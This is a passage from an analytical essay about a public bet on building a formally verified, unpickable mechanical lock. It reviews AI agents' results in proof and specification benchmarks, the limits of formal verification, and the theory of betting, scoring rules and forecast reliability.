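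In August 2026, *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues) tested AI agents on whole code repositories. It used 43 real projects rebuilt in Lean, with an average of about 63 specifications each. An agent got credit for a project only if it wrote all the code and proved that the code met every specification. The best agent completed 27 of the 43. Less than a year earlier, the best single model had solved 18 percent of much smaller tasks. Part of the improvement must come from giving the agents full use of Lean's tools, but it would be hard to explain all of it that way.

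The failures are at least as relevant to the lock. Every agent failed on ten of the projects, and on the hardest ones the best agent proved nothing. The agents struggled most where a property depended on several parts of the program, or where the project had its own mathematical theory. They tended to work on each specification separately, when they needed to build a library of intermediate results that later proofs could reuse. The second of Dougherty's eight steps is to build such a library for mechanical engineering. That library might not be able to reuse much existing work. *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, by Galois, a company that sells verification, says that proofs made in one framework rarely work in another, and that the field has dozens of incompatible formal accounts of the C language, computer memory and other basics.

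People who use these tools for their own projects are more enthusiastic. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) reports using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify more than thirty published algorithms, including a notoriously intricate one for testing how well connected a network is. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that the same tool, given whole lemmas to prove in Coq, an older proof system, did better than systems built specially for the job. Lean (2026), in the slides of a June talk, quotes Son Ho of Microsoft on the company's main cryptography library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) makes the boldest claim. In it, a formal-methods specialist describes building a verified system with a fleet of AI agents and concludes that verification now saves money,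 but admits that one person's experience may not generalise. All these people chose their own projects, so their successes show what is possible but not how often the tools succeed.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who surveyed formal-methods experts with Sarma, Steratore and Bhatt, predicted in June 2026 that large software proofs would arrive by the end of 2027. The results from Ye and colleagues make this plausible for programs that already have a good specification. People who forecast AI benchmark scores have also tended to guess too low, which is a reason not to dismiss his prediction as too optimistic. But the prediction is about software, so it could come true even if nobody has made a lock.

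### Writing the specification

AI is much less reliable at writing specifications than at proving that code meets them. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Proof* on 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. Without a formal specification, Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 85 percent of the bugs, as judged by hidden tests. With a correct formal specification to prove its fix against, it fixed 95 percent. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one.

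Only 56 percent of the specifications the model wrote passed an audit. Ma and colleagues also report failure rates of 51 percent for bugs the model fixed and 92 percent for bugs it didn't, which would put the overall pass rate below half. The figures presumably come from different samples or standards, and "about half" is a fair reading. The process that produced the correct specifications could see the right fix, but people designing a new kind of safeguard have no known solution to consult.

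Most of the bad specifications described only part of the required behaviour. In one bug, a plotting program calculated the frame of a chart wrongly and cut off part of the picture. The correct specification requires every point to lie inside the frame and each side of the frame to touch a point. The second condition is easy to miss, but without it a frame that is far too large would satisfy the specification.

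The theorem in Dougherty's sketch has a similar gap. It requires that any movement that opens the lock be the use of the right key. A solid block of steel satisfies this, since nothing opens it. The specification must also require that the right key opens the lock, and still does after a few thousand uses. These omissions are easy to spot in a one-line theorem, but they would be harder to spot in a specification of a real lock, which would run to many pages.

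Careful reviewers also miss errors. Ye and colleagues checked every specification in their benchmark by hand, then allowed AI agents to submit proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was wrong. The agents found several mistakes that the reviewers had missed. So AI can help find contradictions in a specification, although no proof can show that its author forgot a requirement.

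### Where the proof stops

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing software, made the general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, two months after he offered the bet. He described four levels that engineers have to connect, from top to bottom: the properties people want, such as "nobody gets in without the key"; a specification, which describes what the system does; an implementation, which does it; and reality. He considers the gap between each level and the next a substantial difficulty for all formal methods.

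Verified software has such gaps even though it never leaves the computer. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, researchers have proved that the Rust language's rules prevent a large class of memory errors, but nobody has verified the compiler that enforces those rules. Ma and colleagues could not formally prove that their mathematical versions of Python functions matched the originals, so they ran both on at least 100,000 inputs and looked for differences. Part of the assurance behind a "verified" fix therefore still comes from testing.

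The gap between an implementation and a machine's physical behavior is much wider. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the computer system that helped NASA's Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the design was free of certain errors, but not whether the parachute would open or a faulty transistor would stop the computer.

The guaranteed safe AI proposal deals with this by including a mathematical model of the world, so that the proof covers the system's surroundings as well as the system. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model is accurate. His example was Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans. He said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since nobody knows what much of human genetic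 material does.

A lock is far simpler than a cell, and the physics of metal parts is well understood, but a model of a lock still has to simplify. Hatfield-Dodds warned that proofs about neural networks become worthless if they treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, and a lock model that treats metal as perfectly rigid could fail in the same way. Lock pickers turn the cylinder slightly and feel for the pin that binds first, which works because no two pins are exactly alike. This attack is impossible in a model with identical pins, so somebody could prove a lock safe even though a hobbyist can open it in ten minutes.

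### Bounds in place of exact predictions

Omohundro's answer to much of this is that critics reversed the proposal's logic. He argued that if a system really does guarantee a safety property, a proof of that exists, and making the proof explicit is valuable where practical. He was not claiming that formal methods can guarantee every safety property people might want. He said that making such proofs explicit required no new physics or mathematics, only further progress in proving theorems, writing verified software and translating informal requirements into formal ones.

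He also argued that a proof only has to bound what a physical object can do, not predict exactly what it will do. Suppose a workshop can make a 5-millimetre pin to within 0.02 millimetres. The designer can prove that the lock stays shut for every pin length from 4.98 to 5.02 millimetres, and do the same for springs, friction and temperature. The theorem then covers imperfect locks too, as long as their parts fall within those ranges. Somebody still has to measure the parts, but a good workshop does that anyway.

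Bounds work only for quantities the model includes. If the designer limits force, friction and temperature but overlooks magnetism, the proof gives no protection against a magnet. One commenter argued that design rules produce safe bridges because the engineers who follow them want the bridges to stand, and that someone searching for a bridge that obeyed every rule and still fell down would probably find one. The lock's attackers will search for a similar flaw in the lock, and the terms of the bet give them the design in advance.

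Omohundro's idea of separating the part that senses the key from the part that checks it would make their search harder. For example, the lock might copy the key's shape, close the keyhole, and only then compare the copy with the correct pattern. The proof would only have to show that no movement or force travels from the checking mechanism back to the keyhole, which is a simpler claim about fewer parts than one that follows every way of poking at the mechanism.

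An attacker could then fall back on guessing. The bet requires a design with at least a thousand distinct keys. If there are exactly a thousand, trying them one after another would take about 500 attempts on average, or less than an hour and a half at ten seconds each. Dougherty's theorem would still hold, because the right key would have opened the lock. Raemon, the arbiter, would have to decide whether this counts as picking, which no proof can settle. A designer who anticipated this could allow a million keys, or make the lock jam for a minute after each wrong one.

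### Which steps get faster

Speeding up one part of a project helps only until the other parts dominate. If a project takes time T, and AI does a fraction f of it s times faster, the new total is

(1 − f) × T + f × T / s.

Suppose people would need six years to produce the lock: five for the formal physics, the library and the proof, and one for machining and testing. If AI does the first part ten times faster, the project takes a year and a half, and even at a hundred times faster it takes slightly more than a year. Computer engineers call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

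The eight steps in Dougherty's sketch differ greatly in how much of the work AI can take over.

| Step | What AI speeds up | What stays slow |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put the physics into formal language | Translating equations and checking that they are consistent | Measuring real parts to see whether the equations fit |
| 2. Build a library of mechanical elements | Proving individual results | Organising results for reuse, which defeated agents in the tests by Ye and colleagues |
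| 3. Make a toolkit for designing locks | Most of the programming | Finding out what a workshop can actually make |
| 4. Specify the lock | First drafts and the search for contradictions | Deciding what counts as picking and noticing what is missing |
| 5. State the theorem | Nearly all of it | Checking that it says what people meant |
| 6. Write the proof | Nearly all of it, if the library is good | Little |
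| 7. Make the lock | Some of the design and the machine instructions | Machining, measuring and assembling three consistent copies |
| 8. Try to pick it | Suggesting attacks in simulation | Skilled people with the lock in their hands |

AI helps most with steps 5 and 6, and it can also repeat them with little effort. Dougherty had warned that every change to the lock's design would break most of the proof. A human team could need months to repair it each time a prototype revealed a problem. If an AI system can redo the proof in a day, the designers can revise the lock more often, which should make the finished lock better.

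None of this happens unless somebody decides to build a lock, so causes matter as much as the trend. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that coding agents could make verification affordable for many parts of computing infrastructure, and current projects are concentrated there. ARIA's call funds teams to build verified components for computer security. One funded project, Keystone, is working on the software that serves language models to users. Tegmark's group is verifying the Signal messaging app. These organisations have an obvious use for the result and can distribute a finished program at almost no cost. Goldhaber's forecast depended on a project that combined computing with physical engineering, and when he lowered his estimate he said that none had started.

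Deadlines also limit the physical steps. In early October 2026, the bet's first deadline is less than three months away, so even if an AI system finished a proof overnight, there would be little time to machine and measure three matching locks. The pickers would then have until the end of 2027, but DEF CON is held once a year, in August, so a lock completed in December would get only one public challenge there.

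## The case for asking forecasters to bet

Forecasters can use old hit rates or new proof tools to argue for a wide range of figures for the lock, and they usually lose nothing if they pick the wrong one. People who favour betting want forecasters to lose something when they are wrong. The theory behind this proposal is about a century old and began as a way to measure beliefs, not to improve them.

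In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, wrote a paper on how to measure the strength of a belief. As Donald Gillies explains in *The subjective theory*, Ramsey judged a belief by how far a person would act on it rather than by how strong it feels, because "no one feels strongly about things he takes for granted". He proposed to measure this by offering bets and noting the lowest odds the person would accept. He thought people make such bets all their lives, since anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea independently in Italy and published it first, in 1930. He had his students name odds on Italian football matches and invited the porter to join in, and the porter nearly always did best.

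A person's odds also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose somebody would pay $20 for a ticket worth $100 if the lock succeeds, and $85 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. They would pay $105 for a pair of tickets worth exactly $100. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that people can rule out guaranteed losses of this kind only if their odds obey the ordinary laws of probability. This tests whether the odds are consistent, not whether they are accurate, so someone who gives the lock a 5 percent chance of success and a 95 percent chance of failure passes, and so does someone who says 20 and 80.

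In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Robin Hanson (1990) proposed reforming research through a betting scheme he called "idea futures". He complained that universities reward academics more for telling a good story than for being right. Under his scheme, anyone could bet on a disputed scientific claim, journalists would report the current odds as the consensus, and scientists would be expected to back confident claims with at least a token bet. He cited a precedent from around 1651, when chemical physicians whom the medical schools had shut out challenged their rivals to a trial. The two sides would divide several hundred sick people by lot, treat them, count the funerals and settle a wager of 300 florins. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), Hanson's paper later inspired economists in Stockholm to set up a market on which psychology papers would fail to replicate.

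The economist Alex Tabarrok argued for such bets in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012). Nate Silver, who forecast elections for the *New York Times*, had offered to bet on his presidential forecast. The newspaper's public editor thought he was wrong to do so, but Tabarrok thought the newspaper should require such bets. He explained in *Bets and Beliefs* (2013) that people who bluff lose money, so they bluff less, and that having to agree on terms makes everyone more precise. The bargaining over the lock did this by turning a broad disagreement about formal verification into a claim about three matching locks and a date.

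Bryan Caplan, another economist, goes further in Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically*. He grants that a single bet proves nothing, but he regards a long winning record as a strong sign of good judgement. He also argues that people who refuse to bet know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about. That last claim is the weakest. A fellow writer on Econlib objected that people turn down bets for many reasons besides fear of losing money. Omohundro, who turned down the lock bet, had made no forecast that he could have been bluffing about. Hanson would have excused him, because Hanson wanted to challenge only people who say "This is the way it is", and not those who offer an interesting idea to think about. The economist Tyler Cowen feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied, also on Econlib, that it would tax people who think out loud and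 then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism.

### What an accepted bet reveals

Accepting a bet shows only which side of the break-even point a person's probability is on. If Goldhaber cared only about the money, he gave the lock at least a 9.1 percent chance when he took the bet, but he would also have taken it at 20 or 60 percent. Hatfield-Dodds likewise gave it at most 9.1 percent, which could mean 9 percent or 0.1 percent. Hanson makes the same point about Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died before geologists took it seriously. If Wegener had offered to bet on it at 1-4 odds, he would in effect have been claiming "at least" a 20 percent chance of vindication.

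To find the probability a person assigns, you have to offer them more bets, including some they refuse. Goldhaber would break even at 16.7 percent on a bet at 5:1 and at 25 percent on a bet at 3:1. If he took the first and refused the second, his probability would lie between those figures. Nobody made him such a series of offers. Hatfield-Dodds said he would go "up to" 10:1. If that means he would have refused to give 20:1, he thought the lock had at least a 4.8 percent chance. But he may have chosen 10:1 because it is a round number, or because he disliked the thought of losing more.

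Bettors also have a reason to hide their numbers. Gillies compares them to a share dealer, who will name a low price if he knows the customer wants to sell and a high one if he knows the customer wants to buy. The dealer gives his honest valuation only if he doesn't know which the customer wants. In the betting version, a psychologist asks a man for a number q and only then picks a stake S, which can be positive or negative. If S is positive, the man pays q × S and receives S if the event happens. If S is negative, he takes the other side of the bet.

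Goldhaber's bet also fits this form. He pays 1,000 dollars for a ticket worth 11,000 if the lock passes, so q is 1/11. But he knew he would be the buyer and Hatfield-Dodds knew he would be the seller, so neither had any reason to reveal the worst price he would accept. *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference* (Rabinowicz and Eriksson, 2014) describes the theory's requirement that a bet be fair, meaning that the person would willingly take either side, before its price can measure that person's belief. Neither Goldhaber nor Hatfield-Dodds offered to take the other's side.

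### The lock bet in numbers

Leave out the neutral result for the moment, and let p be the probability that Goldhaber wins. His expected gain in dollars is

10,000 × p − 1,000 × (1 − p) = 11,000 × p − 1,000.

Goldhaber expects to gain 1,200 dollars if he puts the probability at 20 percent, and to lose 450 if he puts it at 5 percent. At any given probability, Hatfield-Dodds's expected gain is the same amount with the sign reversed. If Goldhaber believed 20 percent and Hatfield-Dodds 5 percent, they would expect to gain 1,200 and 450 dollars respectively, or 1,650 in total, even though the bet only moves money from one to the other.

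Now let n be the probability of the neutral result, in which Goldhaber gives 500 dollars to charity and Hatfield-Dodds gives 5,000. If each counts his donation as a loss, their expected gains are

Goldhaber: 10,000 × p − 500 × n − 1,000 × (1 − p − n) = 11,000 × p + 500 × n − 1,000

Hatfield-Dodds gains 1,000 with probability 1 − p − n, loses 5,000 with probability n, and loses 10,000 with probability p, so the expected gain is 1,000 − 6,000 × n − 11,000 × p.

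Goldhaber can therefore expect a profit if p is above (1 − n/2)/11, and Hatfield-Dodds can expect one only if p is below (1 − 6n)/11. If n is 10 percent, the two thresholds are 8.6 and 3.6 percent. The possibility of a neutral result helps Goldhaber a little, because a neutral result mostly replaces a loss of 1,000 dollars with a loss of 500. For Hatfield-Dodds, it mostly replaces a gain of 1,000 dollars with a loss of 5,000. If n is more than one in six, he can't expect a profit even if he is certain that Goldhaber won't win.

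He probably thought n was much lower than that, because a neutral result requires somebody to get most of the way to a lock. Someone who expects no serious attempt should also give the neutral result a very low probability.

Counting the donations as pure loss is also too harsh, since the money goes to a charity both men accept. If each thinks a dollar he donates does as much good as a dollar he keeps, neither loses anything from the neutral result. Both thresholds are then (1 − n)/11, or 8.2 percent when n is 10 percent. If each also values the other man's donation as much as his own money, the original thresholds swap, so Goldhaber gains if p is above 3.6 percent and Hatfield-Dodds gains if it is below 8.6 percent. Two people who agreed that p was 6 percent could then both accept the bet, so accepting it wouldn't show that they disagreed.

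### Interest, default and risk

The time until settlement matters most to the person with the larger stake. If both men had left their stakes for two years with a third party who paid no interest, at a time when savings earned 4 percent a year, Hatfield-Dodds would have given up 816 dollars in interest for the chance to win 1,000. To expect a profit, he would have had to put the lock's chances below 1.7 percent. Hanson proposed that a bank hold the stakes and pay interest on them. Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds did not mention a deposit in their published exchange, so each presumably kept his money and whatever it earned.

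Without a deposit, however, the loser might not pay. LessWrong's page on betting says people should generally either accept a proposed bet or change their belief until the bet looks unprofitable, except when they doubt they would be paid. If Goldhaber thought there was a 10 percent chance he wouldn't be paid, he would need the lock to have a 10 percent chance of success to break even. Both men made their promises in public, on a site whose members know them, so the risk of default is probably lower than that.

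Most people also dislike a large loss more than they enjoy a gain of the same size. Economists often model this by assuming that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount. This barely changes the lock bet for someone with 100,000 dollars, but the effect is much larger for someone with 20,000 dollars, who would lose half their wealth if they lost 10,000.

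| Assumption (leaving out the neutral result) | Goldhaber gains if p is above | Hatfield-Dodds gains if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expected money matters | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| A third party holds the stakes for two years and pays no interest | 9.8% | 1.7% |
| Each sees a 10% risk that the other won't pay | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Each has 100,000 dollars and dislikes risk | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Each has 20,000 dollars and dislikes risk | 11.2% | 6.6% |

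All these costs push the two thresholds apart, so people who nearly agree won't bet. If two people bet anyway, their beliefs probably differ by more than the odds alone would require.

Hanson warned that a stranger who proposes a bet on an odd subject may have worded it as a trap, and that the offer itself is information even when the bet looks impossible to lose. A trap is unlikely here, because Hatfield-Dodds had explained his reasons in public and let Goldhaber negotiate the wording. But Hatfield-Dodds knows a good deal about software testing, so his willingness to risk 10,000 dollars was still some evidence against the lock. Goldhaber may have lowered his probability after reading the offer, and his acceptance reflects only the probability he held afterward.

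### Bets that say little about belief

Noah Smith (2013), in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs*, gave the best-known objection to reading a belief from a bet. Smith, an economics blogger, had bet Brad DeLong that American inflation would go over 5 percent by July 2015, at 50-to-1 odds in his favour. He had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay below 5 percent, giving odds of 25 to 1. If inflation stayed low, he would win one pizza dinner and lose one. If it went over 5 percent, he would win 50 dinners and lose 25. He could not lose overall, whatever he believed about inflation, so his bet with DeLong did not show that he gave high inflation at least a 2 percent chance.

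A single bet can also be a hedge. Smith's other example was someone who bets that a politician they dread will win the presidency, so that the winnings would partly make up for the result. A LessWrong discussion of Smith's post brought up Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes after years of studying them. If they existed, he would be too proud of his work to mind paying, and if they didn't, winning the bet would be a small consolation. Eli Dourado adds in *Some points on betting* that much of what people have at stake in the future, such as their careers, can't be traded.

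Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that ordinary people don't think like this. They consider each decision separately, so when they bet on inflation they think about inflation. The way to learn what someone believes about a question is therefore to press them to bet on it. In a more cautious reply, Tabarrok agreed that bets don't always reveal beliefs but thought they usually do, because most bets are too unusual for anyone to find the opposite bet elsewhere. Goldhaber, for example, would have had trouble finding a second person to bet with about a mechanical lock.

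Hedging could still explain part of Hatfield-Dodds's side. He supported the research, so a successful lock would be good news even though it cost him 10,000 dollars, and if the lock failed, he would be disappointed but win a small sum. Hedging can't explain why Goldhaber accepted. He had co-written the list of projects that included the lock, and he loses money if it fails, so to hedge he would have had to bet against it.

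### The size of the stake

Advocates of betting usually answer worries about risk by keeping the stakes small. Hanson could not imagine that people with strong opinions were unable to risk "even $10 a year" to build a record. The logarithmic model supports him, since for someone with 100,000 dollars, a hundredth of the lock bet (10 dollars against 100) would have a break-even probability of almost exactly 9.1 percent. Small stakes also make hedging pointless, because 100 dollars won't make up for a failed career.

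But when the money becomes negligible, other rewards decide whether people bet. Smith listed ego, fun, posturing and an excuse to go out for pizza, and said he had made the first bet largely to publicise how low inflation was. Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution, the blog he shares with Tabarrok, compared small personal bets to supporting a sports team, and argued that people make them for pride, including pride in having bet at all. He also argued that if people become more rational as they have more to lose, as Caplan had claimed elsewhere, their smallest bets should be a poor guide to what they think. A reader of Caplan's posts on Econlib (2010) similarly objected that a proposed bet of 100 dollars at even odds doesn't show how certain someone is if they are really betting only their reputation.

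The lock bet shows how much the stake matters. If Goldhaber believed 5 percent, the bet would cost him 450 dollars on average, so he would take it only if publicly supporting his cause was worth at least that much to him. Some people would pay that. At a hundredth of the stakes, the expected cost would be 4.50 dollars, and almost anyone who liked the project would pay it. At ten times the stakes, it would be 4,500 dollars, and few people would bet out of loyalty, but aversion to risk would distort the result. Under the logarithmic model, someone with 100,000 dollars would want at least a 13 percent chance of winning before staking 10,000 of it.

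Ramsey saw part of this problem, as he wanted small stakes but worried about people's "reluctance to bother about trifles". Gillies suggests an amount that can't damage the bettor's finances but is large enough to make him think. For a professional with savings, 1,000 dollars fits well. The bet still had rewards besides money. When the two men agreed the stakes, Hatfield-Dodds wrote that he expected to feel pretty good about the process and the outcome, whichever way it went. Goldhaber's acceptance is therefore decent evidence that he gave the lock a probability of about 9 percent or more, but poor evidence that he gave it 20 percent.

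Reputation can also encourage honesty. Someone who loses in public may look foolish, and someone who bets often builds a record that others can check. The harm to a bettor's reputation may matter more to him than the money if his friends admire accuracy, but it is small if they admire loyalty to the cause.

### A score that rewards honesty

Tabarrok proposed a way to remove Silver's temptation to bluff in his forecasts. In a passage quoted in Mother Jones's *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market*, he suggested that the newspaper hold back part of Silver's salary and bet it at the odds his model implied. The newspaper would choose the side at random and tell him only after the election. Because Silver wouldn't know which side his money was on, he would have no reason to overstate or understate the odds.

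But he would have little reason to get it right. Suppose he believes p and announces q. For each dollar the ticket pays out, he expects to gain p − q if the newspaper bets on the event and to lose p − q if it bets against it. The average is zero whatever he announces. Announcing p does make his possible gains and losses smaller overall, so the scheme rewards honesty only in forecasters who dislike risk.

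The Brier score rewards it directly. A forecaster who believes p and states q expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), and (q − p)² reaches its minimum of zero only when q = p. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest expected score by stating what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is "proper".

The squaring is essential. If the score were the plain gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 20 percent likely and stated a probability of q would expect a score of 0.2 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q, or 0.2 + 0.6 × q. That score is lowest, and therefore best, when q is zero. Anyone who thought an event less likely than not would likewise have a reason to call it impossible.

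Brier scoring also encourages forecasters to state their exact probability, whereas accepting a bet shows only that their probability is above or below some bound. People who believe 10 percent and 60 percent would both accept Goldhaber's bet, but they would have to state different numbers to get their best expected scores. However, the penalty for small errors is slight. If a sponsor paid 1,000 dollars minus 1,000 dollars times the score, a forecaster who believed 20 percent but said 10 percent would earn only 10 dollars less on average than by saying 20 percent. A forecaster who needed a day's work to tell 10 percent from 20 might not bother. The sponsor also has to provide the money, whereas in a bet it comes from the two people who disagree.

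Two people can combine the methods by privately writing down their probabilities and agreeing that whoever has the worse Brier score will pay the other the difference between the scores, multiplied by a fixed sum. Suppose the sum is 10,000 dollars, a believer writes 20 percent for the lock and a sceptic writes 5 percent. If no lock qualifies, the scores are 0.04 and 0.0025, and the believer pays 375 dollars. If one does, the scores are 0.64 and 0.9025, and the sceptic pays 2,625 dollars. The odds are 7 to 1, so the bet breaks even at 12.5 percent, halfway between the two forecasts. Each person expects to gain 225 dollars based on his own forecast. Neither can improve his expected result by misstating his probability, because it doesn't affect the other's score.

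This arrangement would have shown what Goldhaber and Hatfield-Dodds each believed if they cared mainly about the money. Pride and loyalty can distort scored forecasts just as they distort bets. An enthusiast who privately put the probability at 5 percent but wrote 20 percent would give up 225 dollars on average at these stakes, and might accept that to look confident.

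## The case against trusting a single number

A well-designed bet or scoring rule can get forecasters to state what they believe about the milestone, but that belief may be of very little use. Some sceptics say that a one-off event like this has no probability. Others think it has one but nobody can find it out. Still others accept an estimate but consider it too rough to act on. People who distrust forecasts often switch between these claims, although each needs a different answer.

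### Whether a one-off event has a probability

If a box holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, anyone can check the 40 percent chance of drawing a white one by drawing many times. The probability in the lock bet can't be checked this way because the bet will be settled only once. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as a frequency in a long series, held that it made no sense to speak of one particular person's probability of dying.

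A frequentist can try to avoid this by placing the event in a class of similar events, but the lock belongs to many classes. It is a mechanical invention, a formal verification project and an idea that AI safety researchers proposed online, and each of these classes has its own success rate. Narrowing the class until everything in it closely resembles the lock leaves only the lock, which has no track record. The data alone can't show which class is right, so frequentists face the reference class problem too.

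Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem also affects people who treat probability as a degree of belief, as Ramsey and de Finetti did. If their theory requires only that a person's beliefs be consistent, it allows any figure for the lock, and it is unclear why anybody should act on that figure. If it also requires that beliefs match known frequencies, it has to specify which frequencies. Hájek's answer is that every probability is relative to a condition, so the lock has a probability only given, say, that it is a mechanical device that nobody has yet paid for. He concedes that this doesn't tell people which condition to use when they make a decision.

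The reference class problem is easier for someone who makes many predictions. A bank that predicts defaults on a million loans can check whether its figures are right on average for young borrowers, rural borrowers and young rural borrowers, and correct them where they are wrong. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that statistical tools can minimise the problem in this way across many predictions, but can't solve it for an individual case.

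The blogger Scott Alexander (2024) argues in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that the claim that one-off events have no probability makes no practical difference. He gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, putting the chance that a president will be impeached at 17 percent. Events to which they give 17 percent happen about 17 percent of the time, and an oil trader who used their figures would do better than one who guessed. If someone still objects to calling the figure a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. This is a good answer to von Mises, but it relies on the team's long record. Nobody has a record of forecasting provably secure machines, so the answer doesn't show that anyone's figure for the lock is reliable.

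### Uncertainty that nobody can price

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty. A glassmaker who knows that 3 percent of glasses crack in the kiln faces only risk, and can add the cost of the broken glasses to the price of the rest. Knight wrote that a business can turn its losses into fixed costs if it knows the probabilities and makes enough ventures.

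With his single bet on the lock, Goldhaber either wins 10,000 dollars or loses 1,000, and he couldn't tell from either result whether 20 percent was right. If he could make a thousand unrelated bets on the same terms, each with a known 20 percent chance, he would win about 200 of them and could count on a profit of around 1.2 million dollars.

Knight thought nearly all action rests on opinion, which lies somewhere between complete ignorance and perfect information, so he did not conclude that people should stop estimating. To form an opinion about something new, people have to group it with things that are similar in some ways and very different in others. Comparing the lock to verified computer chips is an example, and no calculation can confirm that the similarities matter more than the differences.

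In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues that experts who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe should state their ignorance separately. He imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6. The three hidden sides could also have stars, so the "Plausibility" is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because a third of the visible sides have stars. That answer hides the gap between 1/6 and 4/6, which comes entirely from ignorance.

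Lohn writes a judgement as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An analyst could record an expert's "20 percent certain" as (0.2, 0, 0.8), which means the expert has no evidence against the event, or as (0.2, 0.8, 0), which means the expert is fairly sure it won't happen. For the lock, the first expert would have barely looked into it, while the second would have studied the obstacles and think they will probably stop the project. More research could easily change the first expert's mind.

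That is useful to know, but it doesn't settle what to do. Suppose a ticket pays $60 if the die shows a star. The ticket is worth $10 using Belief and $40 using Plausibility. If it costs $25, the buyer has to decide whether the hidden sides probably resemble the visible ones, which again requires something like a probability.

### Estimates too rough to act on

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They say that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or with a reliable theory. Asteroid forecasts have both. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to large ones, and physics indicates how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor find neither suitable cases nor an adequate theory for human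 extinction caused by AI, so they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less. The median estimate among forecasters with strong records was 0.38 percent. In another study, which Lohn cites, the estimates of a worried group and a sceptical group differed by a factor of 250.

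A good record on other questions doesn't settle whose forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor note that nobody should believe an excellent election forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year. They also show that it is hard to detect when a forecaster exaggerates the chance of rare events. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never states a figure below 1 percent. If they answer different sets of questions, each would need to answer about a hundred million for the better forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of getting the better score under a logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. Much of this is because the different sets add a lot of noise. If both answered the same questions, tens of thousands would be enough under the Brier score, but that is still far more than most people will ever answer.

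Narayanan and Kapoor aim this argument at extinction, and it applies only in part to the lock. They think forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable and more meaningful, since someone who has predicted several milestones well will probably predict the next one well. They also hold governments to a higher standard than private people, because a government must justify restricting what its citizens may do, and Goldhaber risked only his own $1,000. Finally, people disagree about whether the lock's chances are nearer 5 percent or 20 percent, which takes far fewer questions to settle than a dispute over one in a million.

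### How much outcomes can teach

If no lock appears, that will be only weak evidence about who forecasts better. It would favour a sceptic who said 5 percent over a believer who said 20 percent by a factor of only about 1.19, so an observer who had found the two equally credible should give the sceptic a 54 percent chance of being the better forecaster. A qualifying lock would favour the believer by a factor of 4 and cut the sceptic's chance to 20 percent. From even odds, the sceptic would need 18 such failures in a row to be favoured by 20 to 1, and a single success would cancel about eight of them.

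Judging a forecaster therefore takes many questions, and we can estimate how many. Suppose someone gives 10 percent to each of n unrelated events, but the true rate is 20 percent. We want a test with only a 5 percent chance of rejecting a forecaster whose probabilities are correct, and an 80 percent chance of detecting this forecaster's error.

The share of events that happen varies around the true rate p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.3/√n if p is 10 percent and 0.4/√n if p is 20 percent. On a bell curve, 5 percent of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so the checker should fault the forecaster if the share is above 0.1 + 1.645 × 0.3/√n. If the true rate is 20 percent, 80 percent of results lie above 0.2 − 0.842 × 0.4/√n. The test is just strong enough when these two values are equal, which gives

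√n = (1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.4) / (0.2 − 0.1) ≈ 8.3,

so n is about 69. The same method gives the other figures below. They are approximate, because small counts don't follow a bell curve exactly.

| Forecaster says | True rate | Unrelated questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 69 |
| 20% | 10% | 83 |
| 20% | 5% | 32 |
| 20% | 15% | 368 |

It would take a few dozen questions to show that a forecaster is wildly optimistic about inventions like the lock, but someone who says 20 percent when the truth is 15 could go a whole career without anyone being able to show the error.

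### Why a thousand AI questions can be worth ten

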